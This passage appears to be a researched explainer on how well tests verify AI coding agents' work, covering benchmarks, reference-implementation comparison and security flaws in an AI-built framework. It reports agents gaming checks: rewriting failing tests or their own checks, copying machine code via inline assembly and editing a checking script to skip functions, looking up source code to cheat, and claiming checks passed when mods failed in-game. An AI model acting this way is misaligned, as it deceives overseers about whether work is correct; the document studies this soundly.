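| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

When an agent's own check fails a program, always trusting the code and always trusting the check are both poor ways to decide which is wrong. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always blamed their checks and changed them, so they caught far fewer faults than before. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro blamed the program and caught nearly as many faults as before, but their checks now included conditions that weren't in the requirement and rejected the correct program much more often.

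### How much a pass on an agent's own tests is worth

A good test of a repair rejects incorrect patches and accepts correct ones, including those that solve the problem differently from the official fix. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked on 619 tasks whether agent-written tests do both. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches from coding agents, had other agents write tests from each issue's description, and ran the tests on every patch.

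GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89 per cent of the wrong patches but accepted only 50 per cent of the correct ones. Opus 5's tests rejected 86 per cent of the wrong patches and accepted 67 per cent of the correct ones. If a patch has an even chance of being correct, passing GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would raise that chance to about 81 per cent. Failing them would be weaker evidence that the patch is wrong, because up to 36 per cent of the rejected patches would be correct.

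The benchmark's headline figure is much lower, at 9.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and no other model did better. It is the share of test suites that recognised the official fix and judged every other patch correctly. The standard is severe because each task has about 133 patches and a single mistake counts as failure. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar standard to older models, with only a few wrong patches per task, and the best score in any programming language was still 25 per cent.

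In Lu and colleagues' study, a patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests, but those can be arbitrary too. In one task, the web server Caddy crashed at startup if its settings listed more than one default network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that officially fails. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that officially passes. The issue doesn't specify the order or the error message. In cases like this, the agent and the official testers fill gaps in the requirement differently, and neither is clearly wrong.

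Those agents judged other agents' patches, whereas Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied agents testing their own. They recorded coding agents repairing real Python projects, and ran the hidden official tests on the patch as it stood at the moment the agent first saw its own test run pass. For the open model Qwen3.6-27B, they classified 893 such moments by what the agent had just run.

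In 52 per cent of these runs, the agent had run the test module that the hidden tests belong to, though its copy lacked the new tests. In those runs, 28 per cent of the patches still failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 40 per cent failed. Choosing the right tests helped, but perhaps not by much. Across all runs, including those in which the agent never saw a pass, 66 to 75 per cent of the model's final patches succeeded, depending on the set of tasks. This comparison is rough, because the agent saw its tests pass more often on some projects than on others.

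### What agents' own tests are good for

Tests written by an agent are still useful, even if the agent did not understand the requirement well. They record how the program behaves today and fail when a later change alters that behaviour. Carlini's agents kept breaking features that had worked, and a test for each feature, whoever wrote it, could have shown them when that happened. The tests also record existing mistakes, so a failure shows that something changed but not which version was right.

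Tests also help an agent find and repair faults while it works. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that they can expose unusual cases and help locate faults, although a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair. In nearly half the runs of one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the agent ran more tests and changed its patch again after its first passing test result. These changes repaired 24 faulty patches and broke 3 good ones. The benefit varies by model, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired after a passing result.

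Learning to write tests may also make a model better at repairing code. Lu and colleagues trained one version of a small model on examples of repairs and another on both repairs and examples of good test writing. The second version repaired 71.8 per cent of issues on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.5 per cent for the first, and 63.3 per cent on a benchmark covering several programming languages, compared with 55.1 per cent. It also had about three times as much training data, which may explain part of the gain.

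### When an agent changes an existing test

When an agent's program fails a test, the agent can fix the program or rewrite the test. In *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, the blogger agnitripathi describes a run on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark built from recent bugs in open-source projects. The agent correctly fixed a bug in conan, a package manager for C and C++, but it also rewrote a unit test to match its own implementation.

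The benchmark recorded an ordinary pass. Before grading, it restores the project's own versions of the test files, which prevents an agent's edits to them from affecting the score but also discards any evidence of those edits. A company using the same agent on its own code would receive the rewritten test along with the fix. Of the four passing runs that agnitripathi examined, three included edits to test files. The sample is tiny and comes from a single agent, and agnitripathi wrote the tool that flagged the edits.

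Changing a test is sometimes right. If the shop decides to start its discount at 150, the test for an order of 100 has to change. A test may also check a detail that nobody requires, such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. And some tests are wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) collected 22 recent cases from Python projects in which an existing test conflicted with what the developers had said they wanted. The study's tool, which compares a test with the written intent, confirmed the conflict in nine cases and produced a machine-checked proof in eight. It wrongly found no conflict in one case and was inconclusive in the other twelve, so proving that a test is wrong can be hard.

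In each of these cases, the reason for changing the test comes from outside the program: a new decision, the written requirement, or a developer's statement of what the test was for. New code failing the test is not a reason to change it, because the test is meant to detect such failures. An agent can propose a change and give its reason, but someone else should approve it. Running the old test on the new code also helps the reviewer see which behaviour has changed.

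### Separating the tester from the programmer

An agent that writes its tests before the code has no program to copy answers from, which removes one source of false agreement. In Zhong and colleagues' study, agents' faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points when they could see a faulty program, which gives a rough idea of how much testing first could help. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, also recommend earlier testing, because the five repair agents they followed through 500 tasks often failed to write a test that reproduced the reported bug. However, the models those agents used are now about two years old. Testing first also doesn't correct a misreading of the requirements. An agent that takes "100 or more" to mean "more than 100" will make the same mistake in both the test and the program.

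A second agent, working in a fresh session with the specification but not the code, doesn't inherit the first agent's reasoning. But if both run the same model, their shared training may well lead them to misread the specification in the same way. The tester in the earlier example repeats a tenth of the programmer's mistakes, but the share is probably higher for two copies of one model.

Having a different model write the tests may not solve this, because separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the versions will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program.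 Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that programmers at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

Supporters of the method disputed the result, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Les Hatton's partial replication with a different program also found that failures were not independent, and that Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory why independence can't be assumed.

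The reason is that some requirements are harder than others for everybody. Suppose 40 requirements in every 100 are ambiguous, and any reader gets an ambiguous one wrong half the time, always in the same way. Each reader then misreads 20 per cent overall, as in the earlier example. If the mistakes were spread evenly over all requirements, two readers would share 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 in 100. But both are wrong on a quarter of the 40 ambiguous requirements, which makes 10 in 100. In general, if θ is the chance that a reader gets a particular requirement wrong,

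chance that both are wrong = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The readers in this example have never spoken to each other and share no training. Their mistakes coincide only because θ varies from one requirement to the next. A separate tester would cut the remaining errors from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, still well above the 2 per cent in the first calculation.

AI models also share more of their background than human teams do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Their errors were correlated, more strongly when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the best available tester may be among the most likely to repeat a good programmer's mistakes. Answering multiple-choice questions differs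 from testing software against its requirements, but the test suites in Egashira and colleagues' study followed a similar pattern. Opus 5's suites caught 54 per cent of all planted faults. Adding the suites by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from two other companies, raised this only to 59 per cent. If the three models' misses had been independent, about 18 per cent of the faults would have escaped all of them, but 41 per cent did.

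A second model is still worth having if it is cheap, because halving the errors is a real gain. Hatton later argued that several versions can make a system usefully more reliable even when their failures are not independent. Disagreements also show which sentences someone should rewrite. In the example with 40 ambiguous requirements, the two readers disagree about 20. They agree on the 10 that both misread, and all the tests for those pass.

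## Comparison with a reference implementation

When a written requirement is ambiguous, an existing program can settle what it means. Suppose the shop that takes 10 per cent off large orders is replacing an old checkout program. An agent that isn't sure whether an order of exactly 100 qualifies can run the old program on that order and see that it charges 90. A program whose behaviour people accept as the right answer is a *reference implementation*. Testers can compare a new program with it by differential testing, the method that Csmith's users apply to compilers:

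1. Start both programs from the same state, with the same files and settings.
2. Give both the same input.
3. Compare what they return and everything they change.
4. Investigate any difference, and keep the input that caused it as a permanent test.

A comparison with a reference implementation can easily miss errors if it checks only returned values. *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (CodeReport Global, 2026) gives an example in which a function acts on an account balance, and the test compares both the returned value and the final balance. A faulty version that returned the right value but left the balance unchanged would pass a comparison of returned values alone. If the function also writes files, sends requests or reports errors, the test has to compare those too.

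A reference implementation makes a strong oracle because it can supply an expected result for any input. At ten comparisons a second, a computer can make 864,000 in a day without anyone working out the right answers by hand. The reference also includes decisions that nobody wrote down. But someone still has to choose the inputs. The key-value store that saved no data would have passed even a comparison with an ordinary store if the inputs had used the benchmark's predictable values.

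### A game that ran before anyone had defined "the same"

People also have to decide which differences matter. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Maurice Heumann (2026) describes a three-month project in which AI agents decompiled a popular first-person shooter, working backwards from the compiled game to readable source code. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009).

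In the first month, three agents rewrote about 80 per cent of the game in C++ and a fourth reviewed their work. The code was very readable but wrong, though Heumann's team was convinced it was good because the game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. The agents had used wrong data types and memory layouts, invented some logic and left out other logic that they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced the original's direct reads of settings from memory with table lookups that took orders of magnitude longer.

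The reviewing agent had the original game to compare against throughout. But the team had also asked for bug fixes and a more modern, portable program, so a difference from the original might be an improvement. Heumann writes that the team "never properly defined 'correctness'". When an agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the justification without checking the original.

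The team then postponed the improvements and adopted a strict definition of sameness. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that in *matching decompilation*, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program. This requires the original compiler and settings, which may be hard to identify. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes inferring from patterns in the machine code that the makers of *Snowboard Kids 2* probably used GCC 2.7.2.

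A byte match is much stronger evidence than a passed test. Identical machine code does the same thing on every input, including inputs that no test covers, provided that the rest of the program supplies the same data. However, a mismatch can be a false alarm, because a compiler can turn two pieces of source code with the same behaviour into different bytes.

Even this check could pass for the wrong reasons. CodeReport Global reports that some of Heumann's agents tried to bypass it with inline assembly, which lets a programmer put machine instructions directly into C++ code. An agent could copy in the original's instructions and get a perfect match without recovering any readable source. Agents also tried to edit the checking script to skip their functions. The team moved the check to its automated build system and added a step to verify that nobody had altered the script.

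By October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the agents had reconstructed 99 per cent of the game's functions, and 83 per cent matched the original byte for byte. Heumann reported that the game was fully playable. For the 16 per cent of functions that were reconstructed but don't match, the byte check can't distinguish a harmless difference in compilation from a real fault, so those functions need ordinary differential testing.

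### Finding the files that a new compiler breaks

A reference implementation can also help locate a fault. Carlini's agents needed this help when they began compiling the Linux kernel with their C compiler. Unlike the earlier test suites, the kernel was effectively one huge test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini solved the problem by building kernels partly with GCC, which he treated as known to be good:

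1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a randomly chosen remainder with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that remainder.
3. If it failed, the script recompiled some of the suspect files with GCC and tried again.
4. This continued until few enough files remained for an agent to find the bug.

Halving the number of suspect files with each build would find one bad file among a thousand in about ten builds. Because each agent started from a different random selection, the agents ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

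Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files of a particular pair. For example, one file may pass a small number to another in a large register, and the code in one of them must clear the unused part. If GCC clears it in both files and the new compiler clears it in neither, the kernel fails only when the new compiler compiles both. Halving the set of files can miss such a pair, because both halves appear to work when the two files are in different halves. Carlini's team of agents also needed delta debugging, which searches for combinations of files that cause a failure.

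This method uses GCC to locate faults, but it detects a fault only when the kernel doesn't work. It misses miscompilations that leave the kernel working, as the fuzzers later showed.

### Querying the reference, hiding it or recording its results

What a match with the reference proves depends on how much access the agent had.

If the agent can *query* the reference while it works, it can observe the required behavior instead of guessing. This is the best arrangement for building the program, but it is weaker as a final check because the agent chooses which inputs to try. An agent that never thinks of an order of exactly 100 won't test one on the old checkout program, and its own comparisons will all match even if the new program handles that order incorrectly. Query access also lets the agent cheat by delivering the old program in a new wrapper.

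If the reference stays hidden until the work is finished, a tester can compare the two programs on inputs the agent has never seen. If the tester generates new random inputs for every version, the rule of three applies and the tests remain informative from one version to the next. However, an agent that has only a written specification may fail because of a detail missing from the specification.

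A *fixed set of tests* records what the reference implementation did on certain inputs. It takes little compute to run, works when the reference is no longer available, and lets researchers test every model on the same cases. But it has the same weaknesses as any other visible or held-out test suite.

Two benchmarks from 2026 combine these arrangements. In both, the agent can run an existing program but can't read its source code, and has to write a replacement from scratch without internet access.

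| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds, on average | None |
| Number of tests per program | Hundreds to thousands | 770 (median) |
| What must match | All printed output, exactly | Whatever each test checks, such as printed text, exit codes or files |
| Limit on each attempt | 7 days and 10 billion tokens (leaderboard) | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
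| A task counts as solved if | Every test passes | Every test passes |

### MirrorCode and one failed test in 2,001

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed *MirrorCode* with METR. The programs that the agent must reimplement include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists. The agent receives the program's documentation and some example tests, and can run the original with any arguments it likes. On average, the benchmark holds out 34 per cent of the tests, so a program that only stored answers to the example tests would fail the held-out ones.

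Scoring takes place in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't pass its calls on to the original. Epoch AI also told an agent to cheat to get a high score, and no attempt succeeded against the current set-up.

One of the programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations.

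No version solved the task under the benchmark's own rule. Epoch AI acknowledges this in a footnote but calls the result near-perfect, and says in its main text that Opus 4.7 solved gotree. The description is fair for a biologist who never edits dates, but the new program may be worse than useless for one whose study depends on them, because a single wrong date could go unnoticed in a long analysis. The new version is incorrect if the specification is "do what gotree does".

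A program can also pass nearly all its tests while some of its commands remain poorly tested. The 2,000 passes came from 2,001 tests of 40 commands, an average of about 50 tests per command. If those 50 were a random sample of how people use a command, passing them all would put its failure rate below about 6 per cent. But the agent could see most of the tests. If gotree's held-out share is close to the benchmark's average, each command has only about 17 unseen tests, and a command that fails in one use out of six could still pass all 17.

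The agent could have found the right answer to the failed test at any time by running the original on the same input. Evidently, it either never tried that case or didn't act on the result.

Epoch AI describes the MirrorCode benchmark as not fully solved. The leaderboard now covers the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Epoch AI gives each model three attempts at each task. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

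### ProgramBench

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used an agent to write the tests as well. For each of 200 open-source programs, the agent read the source code and documentation, ran the program on varied inputs and turned what it observed into tests. It measured which lines the tests had executed and wrote more tests to reach the rest. The team calls this agent-driven fuzzing, but the agent chooses its inputs by exploring the program, whereas Csmith generates them at random.

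In a sample of 100 programs, the new tests covered an average of 80 per cent of the code, compared with 57 per cent for the developers' own tests. To check that the tests could fail, the team ran them on a dummy program that does nothing useful, and an average of 18.5 per cent passed. Automatic warnings about weak assertions reduced that share to 3.7 per cent, and the team discarded the tests that still passed. This check rules out only the weakest tests. Some tests require only that certain words appear in the output, a much looser standard than MirrorCode's exact match.

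When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, none of nine models solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of the tasks. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced the first solution, by GPT-5.5. The model solved the task twice, at different reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

*What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) charts the best score on the public leaderboard for each task as of late August. On almost 50 of the 200 tasks, at least one entry had passed 95 per cent or more of the tests, but only two tasks had a best score of 100 per cent. The lowest best score was 8 per cent, for the video tool FFmpeg. These figures take the best entry for each task, so no single model did as well across all 200.

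The small number of perfect scores is less surprising given how many tests each program must pass. If a program had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of passing each test, it would pass all 770 tests of a typical task only 46 per cent of the time. Dijkstra made the same argument about programs with many components. Yang and colleagues require a program to pass every test because even one failure can point to a fundamental flaw.

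### Why agents stop before they have finished

In 98 per cent of the runs, the agent decided for itself that it was done, so running out of time didn't explain the low scores in May. The agent could have kept comparing its program with the original, but it had no list of what was missing. MirrorCode's visible tests provide at least part of such a list, which may be one reason agents get further on MirrorCode.

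Luan, who works for Factory, a company that sells coding agents, tested this explanation on 24 of ProgramBench's hardest tasks. An agent working alone on gdal, a large program for processing map data, stopped after writing 17,000 lines, and its program passed 36 per cent of the hidden tests. In a second setup, a separate agent first studied the original program and wrote hundreds of comparison cases. The agent writing the new program saw only summaries of what was failing, not the cases themselves. Its program ran to 115,000 lines and passed 90 per cent of the hidden tests.

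With the separate tester, the median score rose from 57 to 89 per cent for Claude Fable 5, from 45 to 75 for Kimi K3 and from 49 to 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few scores fell, including one of Sol's, which dropped from 43 to 21 per cent. Luan ran each combination only once, and the setup with the tester used about 14 times as much computing on gdal. He argues that more computing wouldn't have helped the lone agents, since they chose to stop. But the experiment didn't include a lone agent repeatedly told to continue, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the independent tests rather than extra work.

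### Tests of behaviour that nobody documented

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the testing agent can read the source code and the agent being tested can't. In an extreme case, a program might behave normally except when it receives one secret word. A test of that word would be almost impossible to pass, however capable the agent. The post gives the real example of seqtk, a program that analyses genetic sequences. The tests use two seqtk commands that aren't in the documentation given to the agent.

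Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that the agent can discover anything a test expects, because it can run the original on any input, and that finding unusual behaviour is part of the challenge. But being able to run the original is little help to an agent that doesn't know a command's name. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command, but the seqtk example contradicts that finding. Luan dropped at least one task because a single undocumented setting controlled the score, which gives the critics some independent support.

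Two hidden commands among dozens would slightly lower a percentage score, but they can make the task unsolvable in practice under the rule that every test must pass. The title's stronger claim that the whole benchmark is impossible was wrong, because some of its tasks have since been solved.

In the discussion under the post, a reader pointed out that the published test suites list many tests that the original program fails, even though the original is supposed to define the right answer. One suite had 79, about a tenth of its total. The benchmark marks these tests as ignored and doesn't count them, because Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original doesn't pass consistently. The ignored tests show that an agent's record of what it observed is often unreliable, perhaps because the output depended on the time or the machine. A test with that problem could still be counted if it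 happened to pass every check.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* responds to such complaints with 50 new tasks of the same type and additional checks for fairness, duplicated tests and opportunities to cheat.

### Whether the model remembers the original

The programs in both benchmarks are mostly open source, so the models have probably seen the code during training. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models succeeded on several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may contribute to the results but doesn't dominate them.

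Yang and colleagues instead made the agents use a different programming language from the original's, so that they couldn't recite its code. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, but those of all three GPT models rose slightly. A model can translate code that it remembers, so this doesn't settle the matter either. Looking up the code is a more obvious problem. When the team allowed internet access, a panel of AI judges found that three of the four models tested cheated on 20 to 36 per cent of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, and the team blocked internet access altogether.

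If memory helped the model achieve these results, a company should expect lower scores when an agent rebuilds its private software. But a company that needs a copy of gotree can compare the copy with the original, whether the model remembered the code or reasoned its way to it.

### Copied bugs and harmless differences

A reference implementation has its own bugs, and a perfect copy reproduces them. In the LessWrong discussion, an engineer who had tried MirrorCode tasks by hand described working out exactly what caused a bug in the original, then spoiling a clean design to reproduce it. The engineer didn't recall ever getting a perfect score.

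It is sometimes right to copy a bug, because other software may have come to depend on a wrong total or a misspelt error message, and correcting it would break that software. In other cases the users want the bug fixed, and a program that fixes it will fail the comparison. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these cases, so somebody has to decide for each known bug whether the new program should keep it. Heumann's first month went badly partly because the agents were making these decisions themselves. Bugs that nobody has noticed in the original will be copied without anyone deciding to keep them.

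Exact comparison also rejects differences that don't matter, such as the time printed at the top of a report. Testers usually exclude these details, but each exclusion can make the comparison miss a real fault. Luan's testing agent for gdal compared exit codes, printed output, error messages and every file the programs changed, byte for byte. Across hundreds of cases it allowed only two exceptions, a memory address in debugging output and a date in a file header, and recorded evidence that the original program's own output wasn't stable there.

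In other respects, comparing outputs is too lenient. Yang and colleagues note that a program could match the original on every test while running orders of magnitude slower or using far more memory. The slow settings lookups in Heumann's game would pass any test that compared only results, so a team that cares about speed has to measure it separately.

### Software with nothing to copy

The method's most serious limit is that most new software has no reference implementation. It works best for rewrites and migrations, where the old program is still running. TechSpot gives the example of a bank's batch jobs, whose old and new outputs a team can compare directly.

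A team building something new can sometimes make a partial reference, such as a simple in-memory table for a fast key-value store. The table would be too slow or too small for real use, but its code is short enough for a person to read and check, and a fuzzer can run millions of operations on both programs. As with tests, the simple version should come from a different source than the fast one. It also covers only behaviour that someone has already decided on. For example, the table can show which value a read should return, but not whether the store should still have that value after a power cut.

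## Requirements that no test states

A copy of a program can match the original's output in every comparison and still run slowly or leak one user's data to another. Users also need software that works on real systems and that another programmer can understand and change. Test suites seldom cover these needs, either because nobody wrote them down (the requirement gap) or because test conditions are too unlike real ones (the model gap). Some of these properties would be easy to test if anyone thought of it, but assessing others depends largely on judgement.

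| Property | What a test can check | Cost of testing | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Running time or number of instructions on a chosen task | Low, once someone has built a realistic workload | Which tasks matter and how fast is fast enough |
| Security | Known kinds of attack, and rules such as "no user receives another user's data" | Moderate for known attacks, open-ended for unknown ones | Which findings matter and how much risk to accept |
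| Behaviour in real conditions | The finished program inside the real system, including restarts and reloads | High, because it needs the real system and tests written for it | Which conditions to reproduce |
| Readable structure | Formatting, the size of a change, use of existing functions | Low for these, high for a project's own standards | Whether the design will be easy to change |
| Documentation | Whether it exists and whether its examples run | Low | Whether it would help a reader |

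### Speed

Ordinary tests miss slow code because they use small inputs. Suppose a database finds a record by reading every row when it should use an index. Both methods return the same record. In a test table of 100 rows, reading every row takes up to 100 comparisons, while an index would need about 7, and nobody notices the delay. With ten million rows, it takes up to ten million comparisons instead of about 24. A test that timed the lookup on a small table and a large one would expose the problem in seconds.

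No test measured the speed of the programs that Carlini's C compiler produces, and they run slowly. Regehr found that the compiler has fairly elaborate optimisation passes, which are meant to make compiled programs faster, but that they seem to make very little difference. He would have counted the instructions that the compiled programs execute and given the agents GCC's count, with its optimisations turned off, as a baseline. He speculates that the agents would then have done much better.

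Regehr has firmer evidence from another task, in which he asked Codex to write *transfer functions*, the rules a compiler uses to work out facts about a result before the program runs, such as that the last bit of a number must be zero. A transfer function has to be sound, meaning it never reports a false fact, and should be precise, meaning it reports as many facts as possible. Either goal is easy to meet alone, because a function that reports nothing is sound, and one that may report false facts can be as precise as you like. Codex's first attempts were decent. When Regehr gave it tools that measured both properties, it wrote better transfer functions than he had seen in any real compiler or in his own group's research. They were also rather long, because he had set no limit on their size.

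For the same reason, a speed target needs a strong correctness test beside it, which the key-value store that saved no data lacked.

### Security holes in a rebuilt web framework

In February 2026, Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare, directed AI agents as they built vinext, a replacement for Vercel's popular website framework Next.js. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* reports that the work cost about $1,100 and that vinext covered 94 per cent of Next.js's programming interface. AI wrote almost every line. Faulkner merged each change if the tests passed, and otherwise gave the error messages back to the AI. Other agents reviewed the changes. The project had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests, some taken from Next.js's own test suite. Faulkner called vinext experimental, although one customer was already using it on a live site.

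Hacktron, which sells security scans, ran its AI scanner on the code overnight and got 45 findings (*vinext*, 2026). A Hacktron researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand and rated four as critical, though many of the 24 share a cause and two are negligible. Vercel's chief executive, rauchg, posted that Vercel, a competitor of Cloudflare, had confirmed seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical.

The worst flaw let one visitor's request use another visitor's login. A web server works on many requests at once, switching to another whenever one has to wait. vinext should have kept the details of each request separate, but on Cloudflare's own platform every request used the same shared record:

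1. An administrator, Alice, asks for her dashboard, and vinext puts her login cookie in the shared record.
2. Her request pauses while it waits for data.
3. Bob's request arrives and overwrites the record with his cookie.
4. Alice's request resumes, reads Bob's cookie and builds the page for the wrong person.

The tests sent one request at a time, so the third step never happened. Hacktron demonstrated the flaw with a short script that would also have made a good test. It sent 20 pairs of simultaneous requests and searched each user's pages for the other's name.

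A second flaw came from missing an unwritten rule. To save time, Next.js stores replies from other services and reuses them, but it doesn't share a stored reply between users if the request carried login details. Hacktron says this rule is missing from both the documentation and the tests, and suggests that it grew out of past incidents. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training site, likewise says that such knowledge "was not in any spec". vinext ignored login details when it looked up stored replies, so the first user's profile went to everyone who asked for the same address. A tester who didn't know the rule could still have caught both flaws by testing, with several users at once, a general requirement that no user ever receives another's data.

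The third flaw is harder to anticipate. Web addresses can contain codes for characters, such as `%61` for the letter "a" and `%25` for the percent sign. vinext decoded each address twice and ran the website's login check in between. An attacker who requested `/%2561dmin` got past the check because the first decoding produced `/%61dmin`, which doesn't begin with `/admin`. The second decoding turned it into `/admin`, and the server delivered the protected page. Each piece of code was correct by itself, but the login check and the server used different versions of the address.

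Random testing gives little protection against such attacks. The rule of three bounds how often randomly chosen inputs fail, but attackers choose their inputs, so a flaw that affects one address in a billion is as useful to them as one that affects half. Regehr considers fuzzers extremely useful for security but expects them to miss faults such as misuse of a cryptographic library. People are also needed to judge what a search turns up. Hacktron found that its scanner often misjudged how serious a flaw was, and that deciding which findings mattered was harder than producing them.

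The vinext case doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Hacktron says that first versions written by people are just as fragile, and that the reported problems have since been fixed. A rewrite can also avoid vulnerabilities found in the original. When new vulnerabilities in React and Next.js became public in May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that none of them affected the latest version of vinext.

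### Code that fails inside a running game

Sending two requests at once is an easy way to make a test more realistic, but reproducing real conditions is much harder for software that runs inside somebody else's program. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with mods, which are add-ons that players write for existing games. Its 150 tasks cover 12 games, including Minecraft and Stardew Valley. The agent repairs a mod in 100 of the tasks and writes one from a feature request in the other 50.

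The team tests each mod by building it and loading it into the real game, along with any mods it needs. Test scripts then put the game into a chosen state, perform actions and check the result. In one task, a player's saved equipment has to survive the player's death and a server restart. A function that saves equipment could pass all its own tests and still be useless if nothing calls it when the server shuts down.

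The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 69.0 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed 61.0 per cent. Three of the seven models completed 25 per cent or less. Of the 617 failed attempts, 427 reached the game and failed there. Agents often called functions that the game doesn't provide, packaged the mod incorrectly, or wrote the right logic but didn't connect it to events such as loading and saving. In at least 31 per cent of the failed attempts, the agent had reported that its own checks passed.

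The agents had no access to the game, whereas a person writing a mod would normally try it out before releasing it. The results therefore show how unreliable an agent's own checks are when it can't run the real system. Agents that could run the game would probably do better, but installing and automating it is a large part of the work such tests require. Shen and colleagues also wrote every test by hand, had a person play through each task, and kept only 150 of their 250 candidate tasks.

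### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

An open-source project's *maintainers* decide which changes to merge into its main code. They consider structure, style and documentation as well as tests, so their decisions measure quality more broadly than a test result does.

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compared test results with manual review on 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the human developers' tests. Its success rate on those tests was 38 per cent. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, one per task, and found that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests. The reviewers estimated that those four would need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the roughly 80 minutes that the original developers had taken per task.

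None of the four passing patches included adequate tests. Three had missing or poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, two had other problems with code quality, and one had a fault in its main function. For one of the four, the agent wrote a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one character. The function passed all 26 test cases, and METR judged that it behaved the same as the human version. But it didn't use a helper function the project already had, and it checked its inputs unnecessarily. METR estimated that fixing the patch would take 15 minutes.

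In another task, the agent had to write a function that performs an action on every item in a list. Its version skipped any gaps in the list and returned the list afterwards, while the human version didn't skip gaps and returned nothing. The task description doesn't settle either point, the tests don't cover them, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which behaviour was right.

The study is too small to support conclusions much beyond these examples. Even if maintainers would accept half of all passing patches, a sample of four would contain no acceptable patch one time in sixteen. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

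### How often maintainers reject human work

Reviewers also reject many patches written by people, so the share of AI patches they reject means little without a human baseline. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) includes one. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

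The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human patches. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept for 34 per cent of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

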